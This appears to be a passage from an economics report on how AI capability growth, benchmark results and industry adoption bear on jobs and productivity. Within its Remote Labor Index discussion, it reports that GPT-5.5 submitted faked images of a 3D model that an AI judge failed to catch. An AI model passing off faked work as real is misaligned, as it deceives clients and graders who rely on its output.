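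Even for the rapid scenario, the economists' median forecast was growth of 3.5 percent a year. They expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 55 percent by 2050, and attributed about half of the drop, or 10 million jobs, to AI. They were much less sure about this scenario, and their 80 percent range for growth in 2050 was 1 to 7 percent.

Weak links alone don't easily explain such a low figure. An AI that surpassed people at most mental and physical work would have removed most of the bottlenecks, and the largest gains in the models come at that stage. Growth in the faster of Jones and Tonetti's simulations is well above 3.5 percent by 2030. The economists must also expect slow adoption, limited resources or laws that keep people doing the work. They were asked to allow for such delays, because the survey's scenarios describe what AI can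 do, not how widely people use it.

Karger and colleagues also used the survey to test why experts disagree. They separated differences over how fast AI will progress from differences over how a given level of AI would affect the economy, and the second kind explained most of the spread in long-run forecasts. Two experts could therefore agree on how capable a new model is and still expect very different economic growth.

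## Whether AI improves at all tasks together or at a few at a time

AI could disrupt many occupations within a few years of each other if it gets better at most kinds of work at about the same pace. If it masters one kind of work while still failing at the rest, it would disrupt occupations one after another. Economists first studied this question by estimating which jobs computers could do. Researchers now also give AI models large numbers of tasks and measure how often the models succeed.

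### Exposure estimates

In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford rated how easily computers could take over each of 702 occupations, and estimated that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk from computerisation. They treated each occupation as a whole, but Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected that people with the same job title often do different things. One bookkeeper may enter invoices all day, while another spends half the week helping clients apply for loans. When economists account for these differences by counting tasks, the high-risk share falls to 9 to 14 percent across OECD countries, according to Gupta and Kumar's review of these studies.

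Tyna Eloundou and colleagues estimated that 80 percent of US workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected by language models. They combined ratings from people and GPT-4, and counted a task as exposed if a model could halve the time it took. Exposure was highest in well-paid jobs that require a degree, whereas economists had long expected automation to affect mainly routine work.

All these figures are judgements, made at one point in time, about what computers could do. Nobody tested them by giving computers the work and checking the results. Two occupations could each have 60 percent of their tasks exposed, even if AI already does those tasks well in one and needs another ten years in the other. Exposure figures therefore help estimate how broad a disruption might be, but they are little help in predicting whether it would reach all occupations at once.

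### A test on thousands of ordinary tasks

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT's FutureTech research group tested AI directly on tasks from a wide range of occupations. They contrast two patterns of progress, measuring a task's length by the time it takes a person. In a "crashing wave", AI quickly goes from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding, while much longer tasks stay out of reach. In a "rising tide", AI improves a little each year at short and long tasks alike.

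They began with the O\*NET database and used GPT-4 to pick out tasks on which a language model could save at least a tenth of the time. That left 62.6 percent of the tasks and removed most physical work. GPT-5 then turned each task into realistic assignments of about 150 words that contained all the necessary information. Forty-one language models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered them in up to 700 words.

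People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A 7 meant a manager would accept the answer without edits, an 8 meant it was as good as an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better than an average worker's. The July 2026 version of the study covers 6,648 tasks and more than 60,000 ratings.

Overall, 60 percent of the answers were acceptable without edits, 49.7 percent were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27 percent were better. The next table gives the share of acceptable answers for some of the 22 groups of occupations.

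| Occupations | Acceptable answers | Average time for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours |
| Architecture and engineering | 55.1% | 21.3 hours |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours |
| Business and finance | 55.6% | 13.7 hours |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours |
| Education and libraries | 61.0% | 7.5 hours |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours |
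| Healthcare practitioners | 64.9% | 3.8 hours |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours |

Repair work ranks first only because the study left out the physical repairs. The models might have had to explain a fault or plan a maintenance schedule, but they did not have to replace a pump. They could only write text, so they could not run a program and correct it, as coding agents do. This may explain why computing ranks in the lower half, even though AI is supposed to transform software first.

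The gap between legal work and repair paperwork is about 19 percentage points. The best models of each period improved by 7.9 to 10 points a year, so legal work was roughly two years behind. If AI keeps improving at the same rate in both, the two could change within the same few years.

### How success depends on length

To find out which pattern fits, Mertens and colleagues estimated how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Across all their models, the result was

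ln(p / (1 − p)) = 1.02 − 0.27 · log₁₀ T

where p is the chance that an answer is acceptable and T is the time a person would need, in minutes. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of success, so a 60 percent chance means odds of 1.5. The slope, −0.27, means that a task ten times as long has odds about a quarter lower. When the team analysed data on software tasks from the evaluation group METR in the same way, the slope was −1.08, which lowers the odds by about two thirds.

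The table below converts both slopes into success rates, with both curves set to the same rate for a one-hour task so that they can be compared.

| Time a person needs | Slope of −0.27 | Slope of −1.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 68% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 63% |
| 10 hours | 57% | 37% |
| 100 hours | 50% | 17% |

With the flatter slope, AI does almost as well at long tasks as at short ones, so an improvement raises success rates at all lengths. With the steeper slope, AI already succeeds at nearly all short tasks and fails at nearly all very long ones, so most of the gains come at the lengths in between, which it is just starting to manage.

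The gains from newer models also fit the rising-tide pattern. The slope was −0.27 for leading models from 2023 and 2024 and −0.28 for those from 2025, so the newer models did better by nearly the same amount at every task length. The gains were also broadly similar across groups of occupations, with a few exceptions. Larger models, by contrast, outperformed smaller ones mostly on short tasks. Mertens and colleagues suggest that models may need extra training in combining steps to do long tasks.

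They also calculate that the length of task AI can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. This overstates the pace of progress. Doubling the length of a task lowers the success rate by only about two percentage points, so a very small improvement in the success rate is enough to double the length. They therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate itself. The best models' success rate on tasks of an hour and a half rose from about 60 percent in spring 2024 to just over 70 percent in summer 2025.

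### The projection for 2030

If progress continues at that pace, the best models will give acceptable answers to most of these tasks 88 to 97 percent of the time by 2030, depending on the length of the task. The range is 85 to 96 percent for answers as good as an average worker's and 78 to 91 percent for better ones. Mertens and colleagues regard this as an upper bound, because AI companies may not be able to keep increasing computing power so quickly and better algorithms may become harder to find. The projection also assumes the slope stays the same. None of the models tested was newer than August 2025, so it is not possible to tell from these data whether the much more capable agents of 2026 have departed from the pattern in either direction.

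A success rate of 90 percent would be enough for some jobs but not for others. The study's figures imply that AI's odds of success grow by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Going from 90 to 99 percent means raising the odds from 9 to 1 to 99 to 1, which would take nearly seven years at that rate. If AI were equally good at writing product descriptions and checking drug doses, a shop that tolerates one bad description in ten might start using it years before a hospital that tolerates only one wrong dose in a hundred. Differences in the error rates employers tolerate could therefore spread the changes out far more than the two-year gap in ability between legal work and repair paperwork.

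Mertens and colleagues think a rising tide would give workers and governments several years' warning, since AI would be unlikely to go from poor to excellent at a large group of tasks within a single year. But they also think workers could not protect themselves for long by moving to other text-based tasks that AI currently does less well. This supports Amodei's argument about retraining, at least for text-based work.

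### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of AI progress gives a less gradual picture. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50 percent time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete half the time. An AI with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person two hours, and it usually finishes several times faster than the person would.

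METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures time horizons. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and computer security to do the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It has each AI attempt every task six times, fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50 percent. Nearly all the tasks involve software, machine learning or security, and a computer can check the answers.

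GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, about twelve. In January, she had forecast that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she thought that much too conservative. However, the 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks.

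The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. Horizons doubled a little less than twice a year between 2019 and 2025, and more recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

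A researcher at METR (2026) found in March that the choice of tasks causes more uncertainty in the horizons than the statistics do. Only about 230 tasks covered lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and none was longer than 30 hours. A different mix of tasks could give quite different horizons.

Equal growth in the horizon doesn't always mean equal progress, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This would look like a wave to anyone whose work consisted of tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, because AI would become able to do the 3-minute and 30-minute ones at nearly the same time.

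In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that progress was still exponential on tasks whose answers a computer can check, but that models did worse where success depended on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same month, METR (2026) described Claude Mythos 5.2 as a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on "verifiable tasks".

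This is the clearest evidence that progress is uneven, and it fits the expectation that developers will close gaps first where mistakes are easy to detect.

### How far apart waves would arrive

Even if METR's steeper curve applied to all work, AI could still reach different occupations at almost the same time if it improved fast enough. In the MIT study, the average task took 3.2 hours in office support and 21.3 hours in architecture and engineering. A time horizon of 3.2 hours would have to double fewer than three times to reach 21.3 hours. That would take about eleven months if the horizon doubled every four months, and just over a year and a half if it doubled every seven.

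Differences between fields matter more than differences in task length. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. If AI can manage ten-hour tasks in one field but only 36-second tasks in another, the gap is a factor of a thousand, or about ten doublings, which would put the second field three to six years behind. A lag of that size is compatible with the all-at-once view if the trends hold, but METR has no comparable trend for work that depends mainly on judgement.

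### Why the MIT and METR results differ

METR tests software tasks and the MIT study tests all kinds of office work, but this can't explain much of the difference between their results. In the MIT data, the slope for computer and mathematical occupations was −0.29, almost the same as for the whole sample.

Mertens and colleagues examined several other explanations for the difference. METR's tasks include some that take only seconds, which AI almost always gets right, but leaving out the shortest tasks changed the slope only from −1.08 to −0.99. Combining strong and weak models could have flattened the MIT curve, but the curves for individual models were mostly flat too. Workers may also have misjudged how long the tasks would take. To explain the whole difference, the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5, which the team considers implausible.

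An error of that size seems less far-fetched for the longest assignments. Some took people several days, according to the raters, yet each was described in about 150 words and needed an answer of no more than 700. A rater who reads a short brief for a drainage system may be thinking of the days a real design takes, while the AI only has to outline one. Long tasks would then be easier in the study than in real life, and the curve would be too flat. The team notes that 84 percent of answers were under 600 words, so the limit rarely mattered, but that doesn't show that the assignments were as hard as the jobs they represented.

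The most likely reason for the difference is that METR's tasks have more steps that depend on each other. If an AI gets each step right 99 percent of the time and one error ruins the result, it has a 90 percent chance of completing ten steps, a 37 percent chance of completing a hundred and almost no chance of completing a thousand. Computer programs often work this way, because one wrong line can make a program fail every test, whereas a marketing plan with one weak paragraph may still be good enough to use.

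Part of this contrast comes from how the work was graded. METR's software usually checks whether the result works, while the MIT raters judged whether a manager would accept a piece of writing and could miss a false claim that would cause trouble later. Automatic grading can also be too generous. METR found that AI agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

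Both results could be correct for the kind of work they studied. AI would then improve gradually at writing, planning and advice, and more abruptly at tasks that require a long chain of steps without errors. Neither result applies to mainly physical tasks.

AI's average performance can also rise smoothly while its performance on individual tasks jumps. On METR's tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A success rate of 50 percent can mean that AI has mastered half the tasks and can't do the other half at all. If a new model masters ten more tasks out of a hundred, the average rises by only ten points, but the change is abrupt for people who spend their days on one of those ten tasks. Steady improvement across the economy could therefore consist of many abrupt changes that each affect a few tasks,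 much like Berger's staggered transitions.

Researchers have too few tests to foresee most of those waves of improvement. *A benchmark map of the US economy*, by Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, matches 29 public benchmarks to the tasks in O\*NET. It counts an occupation as covered if at least one of its tasks has five or more test questions. By that standard, the benchmarks cover 208 of 923 occupations, including 29 of 36 in computing and mathematics but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners and 9 of 62 in education. AI's abilities may look uneven partly because researchers test some occupations more than others. Uneven testing could also make the abilities themselves more uneven, because developers find it easier to fix weaknesses they can test for.

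### From single tasks to whole projects

Other tests use larger pieces of work. GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, compares AI's work with that of professionals in 44 US occupations. It covers fewer occupations than the MIT study, but the comparison is more direct because graders see a professional's work beside the AI's.

The Remote Labor Index, run by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses still larger pieces of work. It measures the share of freelance projects that AI agents complete to a paying client's standard. Its 240 projects come from the freelancing site Upwork and cover 23 fields, and each typically took a person 11.5 hours. Fable 5 scored 16.1 percent in July 2026, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 at 6.3 percent, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese press report. US export controls stopped Fable 5's test after 218 projects, but it would have scored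 14.6 percent even if it had failed the other 22.

The fitted curve in the MIT study predicts that about 56 percent of older models' answers to an 11.5-hour task would be acceptable. Much of the gap probably comes from what the AI has to deliver. The freelance projects involve 72 file types, and an architect's client needs drawings that open in the right program rather than a description of them. So 56 percent is a poor guide to how much of an architect's work AI could take over.

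Progress on whole projects has recently been much faster than in the MIT projection. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 16.1 percent in about eight months, which multiplies the odds of success by more than seven. The MIT figures imply a factor of about 1.4 in a year. Some of the increase came from better use of the models. In the newest test, a second AI agent acted as a demanding client and sent work back until it accepted the result, and Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $50 for the other models. But employers could make the same changes, so the resulting gains are part of what AI can now do.

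The index agrees with the MIT study on one point. METR's time horizon assumes that tasks taking people longer are harder for AI. The Chinese report says this assumption "failed" on these projects, although it holds in programming. An AI that manages a twenty-hour data analysis can fail at a two-hour animation, because using animation software may be harder for it.

The index's scores also depend on the grader. When the Center for AI Safety tried using AI to judge the projects, it scored GPT-5.5 almost three times too high and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times too high. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a 3D model, and a judge could detect the fakes only by opening the 3D model. An employer that relied on AI to check AI's work could overrate it too.

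AI companies' own figures also suggest that benchmarks overstate what AI can do at work. OpenAI and Google have published estimates of the length of task their models can complete on internal projects. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these with estimates based on METR's chart. At an 80 percent success rate, the chart-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam had to infer the chart-based estimates from the models' scores on Epoch AI's general index, and critics replied that this index may be a poor guide and that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible.

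If horizons on real work and on benchmarks grew equally fast, a factor of 33 would amount to about five doublings, or a delay of 20 months to three years. That would postpone the effects on jobs without spreading them out. But Naam also found that the horizon on OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than one would predict from the chart. If that continues, the delay will keep growing.

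### From projects to jobs

A job involves more than completing a list of tasks. Suppose an AI gets each task right 90 percent of the time, its errors are independent, and a week's work contains 20 tasks. It would finish only about one week in eight without a mistake. People make mistakes too, but they often notice them, ask a colleague or remember what went wrong last time.

An employee also knows things that the tests either leave out or hand to the AI. METR compares AI with a new hire or an outside contractor, not with someone who has worked on the project for years. In the MIT study, every assignment came with all the information needed. Finding that information may be most of the work for an insurance adjuster who has to get a builder, a policyholder and a surveyor to agree on what happened. Hong and colleagues add that developers sometimes train models to do well on particular benchmarks.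 This helps explain why the models that lead Epoch AI's index can still fall short of its standard for employees.

Gupta and Kumar think that AI agents will close much of this gap, for paralegals as well as bookkeepers. An agent given a paralegal's goal instead of the separate tasks could decide which clause to research first, find the cases, draft the memo and check the citations.

Their calculation probably makes this look easier than it is, though. It reduces a task's score by 25 percent if the description contains words such as "negotiate" or "counsel", and by 30 percent for words that suggest legal responsibility. Only one of a sales representative's 15 tasks triggers a reduction. "Consult with clients after sales" does not, although it involves dealing with people. Gupta and Kumar acknowledge that this method misses many such tasks and so overstates how much of a job an agent could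 do alone.

Occupations could also fare differently even if AI took over the same share of tasks in each. Mertens and colleagues cite work by David Autor and Neil Thompson, who found that the effect on wages depends on how much expertise the automated tasks require. If AI takes over an accountant's data entry, the remaining work requires more skill, so fewer people can do it and it may pay better. If AI takes over the part of a job that needed years of training, more people can do the rest, and pay may fall. AI that improved at all tasks together could therefore raise wages in one occupation while lowering them in another in the same year.

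## How quickly different industries take up AI

Industries adopt AI at different speeds, so it could become good at the work of banks, shops and building firms in the same year and still change them years apart. The US Census Bureau, which publishes the most frequent figures, asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in any part of their business during the previous two weeks. For the period ending 1 November 2026, 25.0 percent said yes, up from 17.3 percent a year earlier, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's analysis of the data.

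The Bureau's sample contains about 1.2 million businesses and leaves out farms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 10 percent of businesses responded over the winter of 2025–26, so the results could be skewed if AI users are more likely to reply. Goldman Sachs' AI adoption tracker isn't an independent check, because its figure comes from the same survey (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI is saving workers up to an hour a day*).

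### Leading and lagging industries

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports AI use by industry for early May, when 19.8 percent of businesses nationwide used AI. The share was 39.7 percent in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, 33.9 percent in finance and insurance, and about 14 percent in retail.

The same two industries lead in payment records. Ramp, which provides company cards and expense software, tracks how many of its customers pay for AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) ranks the industries in Ramp's data from highest to lowest adoption: information, finance, manufacturing, retail, health care, construction, and hotels and restaurants. Health care does better in the Census survey, where its adoption is slightly above the national average. Ramp's figures leave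 out free tools and AI features inside other software, so they would miss a clinic whose records system drafts its notes.

Deep use of AI is less common. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, a 2026 paper, scores large American companies from 1 to 5 on how far they had built AI into their business in 2025. More than half of firms scored 4 or 5 in only three industries: software, semiconductors and computer hardware. Banks and insurers were near the top of the next group.

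Differences between occupations are larger still. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed American workers four times between August 2025 and May 2026 about generative AI, which produces text, images or other media on request.

| Occupation | Workers who use generative AI for their job |
|---|---|
| Computer and information research scientists | 87.3% |
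| Chief executives | 79.7% |
| Software developers | 78.8% |
| Stockers and order fillers | 14.8% |
| Janitors and building cleaners | 13.8% |
| Licensed practical nurses | 10.4% |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 7.6% |
| Animal caretakers | 5.3% |

Bick and colleagues describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". More than 20 percent of workers use generative AI in four out of five occupations, but more than 70 percent use it in only about one in six. Adoption is below 70 percent for every task, and is highest for reading documents to gather technical information, at 61.3 percent. Two people with the same job title therefore often differ in whether they use AI.

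### Why the figures differ so much

Published adoption rates range from about 5 percent to nearly 90 percent. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the business figures from McKinsey, Ramp and the Census Bureau. The worker figures come from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which uses the same survey as Bick and colleagues, and from a Gallup study reported in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026).

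| What the researchers counted | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents whose organisation regularly uses AI (McKinsey) | Nearly 90% | May to June 2026 |
| Ramp customers that paid for AI during the month | 55.9% | September 2026 |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job (Harvard) | 40.5% | August 2026 |
| Employees who use AI at least weekly (Gallup) | 28% | Published October 2026 |
| Businesses that used AI in the past two weeks (Census) | 25.0% | October 2026 |
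| Work hours spent using generative AI (Harvard) | 5.3% | August 2026 |

Much of the difference comes from firm size. Firms with at least 250 staff make up 0.9 percent of American firms but employ 56.2 percent of workers, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). In the Census data to early October 2026, 40.7 percent of these large firms used AI, compared with 21 to 24 percent of firms with fewer than 50 staff, according to *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026).

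An economy's AI adoption rate depends on how it is measured. Suppose an economy has 99 firms with 10 workers each and one with 1,000. The large firm and 15 of the small ones use AI, so 16 percent of firms have adopted it. Those 16 firms employ 1,150 of the 1,990 workers, or 58 percent. If 40 percent of their staff use AI, 23 percent of all workers do. If those workers use it for a tenth of their time, AI is used in 2.3 percent of work hours.

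McKinsey's figure is high partly because 36 percent of its respondents work for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. Other surveys reach people who may be unusually keen on AI. Goldman Sachs' *Ninety-three percent report positive business impact* found that 76 percent of the small-business owners surveyed used AI, but only 14 percent had fully integrated it into their core operations.

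The measured rate of AI use also depends on how the question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked about AI used in "producing goods or services", which many businesses would not take to include drafting emails. When the Bureau began asking about "any of its business functions", the national rate rose from about 10 to 18 percent, as Tabarrok (2026) noted in *AI and Employment*. In October 2026, because of an executive order, the Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI" instead of AI. This made little difference, with the rate going from 24.6 to 24.2 percent and then to 25.0.

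Workers often use AI before their employers officially adopt it. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) found that 86 percent of respondents working in education in the EU used AI, although only 22 percent said their organisation had adopted it. In American health care, by contrast, workers use AI less than people in other occupations, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Health Care Workers Report Lower Workplace AI Use Than Peers* (2026), while health care businesses report slightly above-average use. These can both be true because a clinic counts as a user even if only its billing office uses AI.

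Data from AI companies measure how much people use a product and for what. Anthropic (2026) reported in June that computer and mathematical work made up about 30 percent of Claude usage, compared with 4 percent of US employment. A few programmers who run AI agents all day can account for more usage than many teachers who ask one question a week.

Researchers usually have to guess a user's occupation from the conversation. Bick and colleagues point out that more than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations in one dataset fell under "edit written materials or documents", a task assigned to occupations that employ only 2.4 percent of workers. Many of those users were probably lawyers, managers or scientists editing their own work. Chat records can therefore exaggerate how concentrated AI use is in a few occupations.

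### Personal computers, the internet and AI

By most measures, people have taken up generative AI faster than they took up personal computers or the internet. The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) compared the three by counting years from the first mass-market product: the IBM PC in August 1981, the internet once it opened to commercial traffic in April 1995, and ChatGPT in November 2022. Nearly 40 percent of working-age Americans used generative AI after two years. The internet took about five years to reach a similar share, and the PC about twelve.

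The data series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* puts the share of adults using generative AI, including for personal use, at 44.6 percent in the third quarter of 2024 and 61.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026. At work, AI initially spread about as fast as the PC had, but later spread faster. According to estimates from Harvard's tracker, generative AI reached about 44 percent of workers in a third of the time PCs took.

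The comparison is better evidence about access than about disruption. An employer who wanted PCs had to buy machines and train staff to use them, but most office workers already had everything they needed to open ChatGPT. A PC probably also changed more of a clerk's working day than asking a chatbot a few questions does. AI users' average weekly hours at work stayed roughly flat between late 2024 and May 2026, even as the number of users grew.

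It is unclear whether use at work is still rising. In the survey behind the Harvard tracker, the share of workers using generative AI rose from 40.7 percent in November 2025 to 45.2 percent in May 2026 (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*), but by August it was back to 40.5 percent. The Census figure for businesses kept rising over the summer, so the drop may be a quirk of one survey round. It may also mean that some workers tried AI and stopped.

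### Whether the gap between industries is narrowing

If AI were reaching every industry at once, the lagging industries should be catching up, and older figures seem to show that they are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives adoption rates from 18 percent in information to 1.4 percent in construction and agriculture, a thirteenfold difference. By May 2026, the rate in information was less than three times the rate in retail.

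That comparison is misleading because it covers different industries and because the new question raised low rates proportionally more than high ones. Allen's figures imply that the change of wording raised the rate for professional services from about 23 to 33 percent and the rate for manufacturing from about 5 to 12 percent. The ratio between the two rates fell from nearly five to less than three, although neither industry had necessarily changed its use of AI.

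Surveys of workers avoid this problem. Allen reports that the share of manufacturing workers using generative AI rose by 14.5 percentage points in the year to November 2025, from about 25 to 40 percent. In finance the share rose by around 30 percent, or about 14 or 15 points, to 63 percent. Use grew faster in manufacturing in relative terms, but the gap between the two industries stayed at roughly 23 points. In the Census survey of businesses, finance's lead had been growing, and its rate more than doubled in the last year that the survey used the old question.

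Businesses' own plans suggest that the gap will persist for now. In May 2026, about 42 percent of information businesses and 17 percent of retailers expected to use AI within six months, a difference of 25 points, almost the same as before. Such forecasts have become fairly accurate. According to TechInformed, a US Bureau of Economic Analysis study found that just over 20 percent of businesses in late 2025 expected to be using AI six months later, and just over 21 percent were.

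The national rate of AI use by businesses has been rising by about 8 percentage points a year. At that pace, retail would reach the information sector's May 2026 level in a little over three years. At the pace retailers expect, about 3 points in six months, it would take more than four. A lag of that size is compatible with the view that AGI would disrupt all sectors at once, but it measures only when businesses start using AI for anything, not when they will reorganise around it.

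The ranking of industries by AI use has also been stable. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) compared sectors' use of AI before generative AI with their use in 2025–26 and found a correlation of 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect match. AI use correlates about as strongly with the use of cloud computing (0.92) and specialised software (0.90). Generative AI has so far spread across industries in the same pattern as earlier digital technology, even though it takes less specialist knowledge to use.

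Bonney and colleagues found that 57 percent of businesses using AI used it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing. Distribution, production and sourcing were among the least common. A retailer and a software company may therefore both count as AI users because they write advertisements with it, even if only the software company uses it to make what it sells.

### What makes an industry adopt sooner

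Falling prices speed up AI adoption in every industry. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, AI work that costs a dollar in January would cost about 8 cents the following January.

Falling AI prices help some industries far more than others. For a shop that wants to rewrite a million product descriptions, AI might be most of the cost, so a 13-fold fall in price could make an unaffordable project affordable. But if a draft contract costs $1 in AI fees and $100 in a lawyer's time to check it, the same fall reduces the total only from $101 to $100.08. Cheaper AI therefore helps most with work where mistakes are harmless or easy to spot, and it could widen the gap in adoption between industries.

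Access to data is another obstacle. Bick and colleagues found that clerical and administrative jobs have low AI adoption relative to their exposure. They suggest these workers may have modest technology skills and face compliance or data privacy rules. Jobs with high adoption relative to their exposure tend to give workers a lot of freedom, which may help explain why chief executives are ten times as likely as receptionists to use AI. A chief executive can decide to paste a document into a chatbot, which a receptionist at a medical practice may not be allowed to do.

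*Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) links AI adoption in the US and Europe to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage staff to use AI. Workers who use AI for one task are also more likely to use it for others, perhaps because they have already learned how. If so, AI use will spread to more tasks first in the occupations that adopted it early, which would help them stay ahead.

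The effects of liability and licensing are harder to measure. The tasks for which nobody in Bick and colleagues' survey reported using AI include assisting with medical procedures, collecting samples from patients and driving trucks. Mistakes in these tasks can injure people, but a chatbot also can't do physical work, so the survey doesn't show how much liability matters. Regulations that cover all of health care can't explain why AI use differs within it. Nursing and residential care homes use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services, according to Kent Applied.

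Licensing rules can keep AI from saving much labour long after a profession adopts it. Suppose an engineer needs five hours for a set of structural calculations, which a licensed engineer must by law approve. If AI does the calculations and the engineer spends three hours checking each set, AI saves 40 percent of the time. If the regulator later allows engineers to check only one set in ten, the average checking time falls to 18 minutes per set and the saving rises to 94 percent, even if the AI is no better. Regulators differ by profession, and in the US often by state, so similar AI systems could transform licensed work at very different times.

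Industries that adopt AI years apart might still all cut staff during the same recession. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an analysis by the Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs. He found that the share of Americans in routine jobs held steady while the economy grew and dropped sharply in downturns, when firms tended to automate work and cut labour costs.

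### Productivity in the industries that adopt most

AI's direct contribution to productivity across the US economy is probably still small. The Harvard tracker estimates that generative AI saved workers 2.1 percent of all work hours in August 2026. If workers spent all that time producing more, output per hour would be about 2 percent higher than without AI, a gain spread over nearly four years. Workers who use the time for longer breaks or more careful work would add less to measured output.

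Productivity appears to have grown much faster in the industries that use AI most. In *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment*, Wilkins (2026) reported a calculation by the financial researcher Eric Basmajian that annual productivity growth in information, professional services and finance had risen from a trend of 2.2 percent to 5.0 percent since 2022. Basmajian added that only about 15 percent of jobs seemed to be affected. If those jobs produce about 15 percent of economic output, the extra 2.8 percentage points would raise national productivity growth by about 0.4 percentage points a year.

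AI is unlikely to explain the whole acceleration. After four years, growth of 5.0 percent a year leaves output per hour about 11 percent higher than growth of 2.2 percent would. Even if AI saved workers in these industries three times as much time as it saves the average worker, the time saved would account for only a little over half of that difference. The timing also fits poorly, because only 3.7 percent of American businesses told the Census Bureau in September 2023 that they used AI to produce goods or services.

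Productivity can also rise without any increase in output. Its growth rate is approximately

growth in output − growth in hours worked

so a figure of 5 percent could mean that an industry produced 5 percent more with the same staff, or that it produced 2 percent more while cutting hours by 3 percent. According to Wilkins, the *Financial Times* raised this as a caution about Basmajian's figures, which might partly reflect lower headcount.

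Layoffs can raise output per worker while total output falls. Suppose a firm has 80 experienced workers who each produce $110,000 a year and 20 juniors who each produce $60,000. Together they produce $10 million, an average of $100,000 each. If the firm dismisses the juniors and the others work as before, total output falls by 12 percent, but output per worker rises by 10 percent. An economist who saw only the second figure might wrongly conclude that AI had made the workers more productive. If AI did let the remaining workers take over the juniors' work, the firm would still produce $10 million, and output per worker would rise by 25 percent.

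Some evidence suggests that businesses that use AI are expanding rather than shrinking. In the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment*, businesses in the bank's region mostly said that AI helped them produce more with their existing staff. But in Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues' *Firm Data on AI* (2026), nine in ten executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia reported no effect on either employment or productivity over the previous three years. That is hard to reconcile with a large AI-driven boom in the leading industries, unless executives are poor judges of what has changed.

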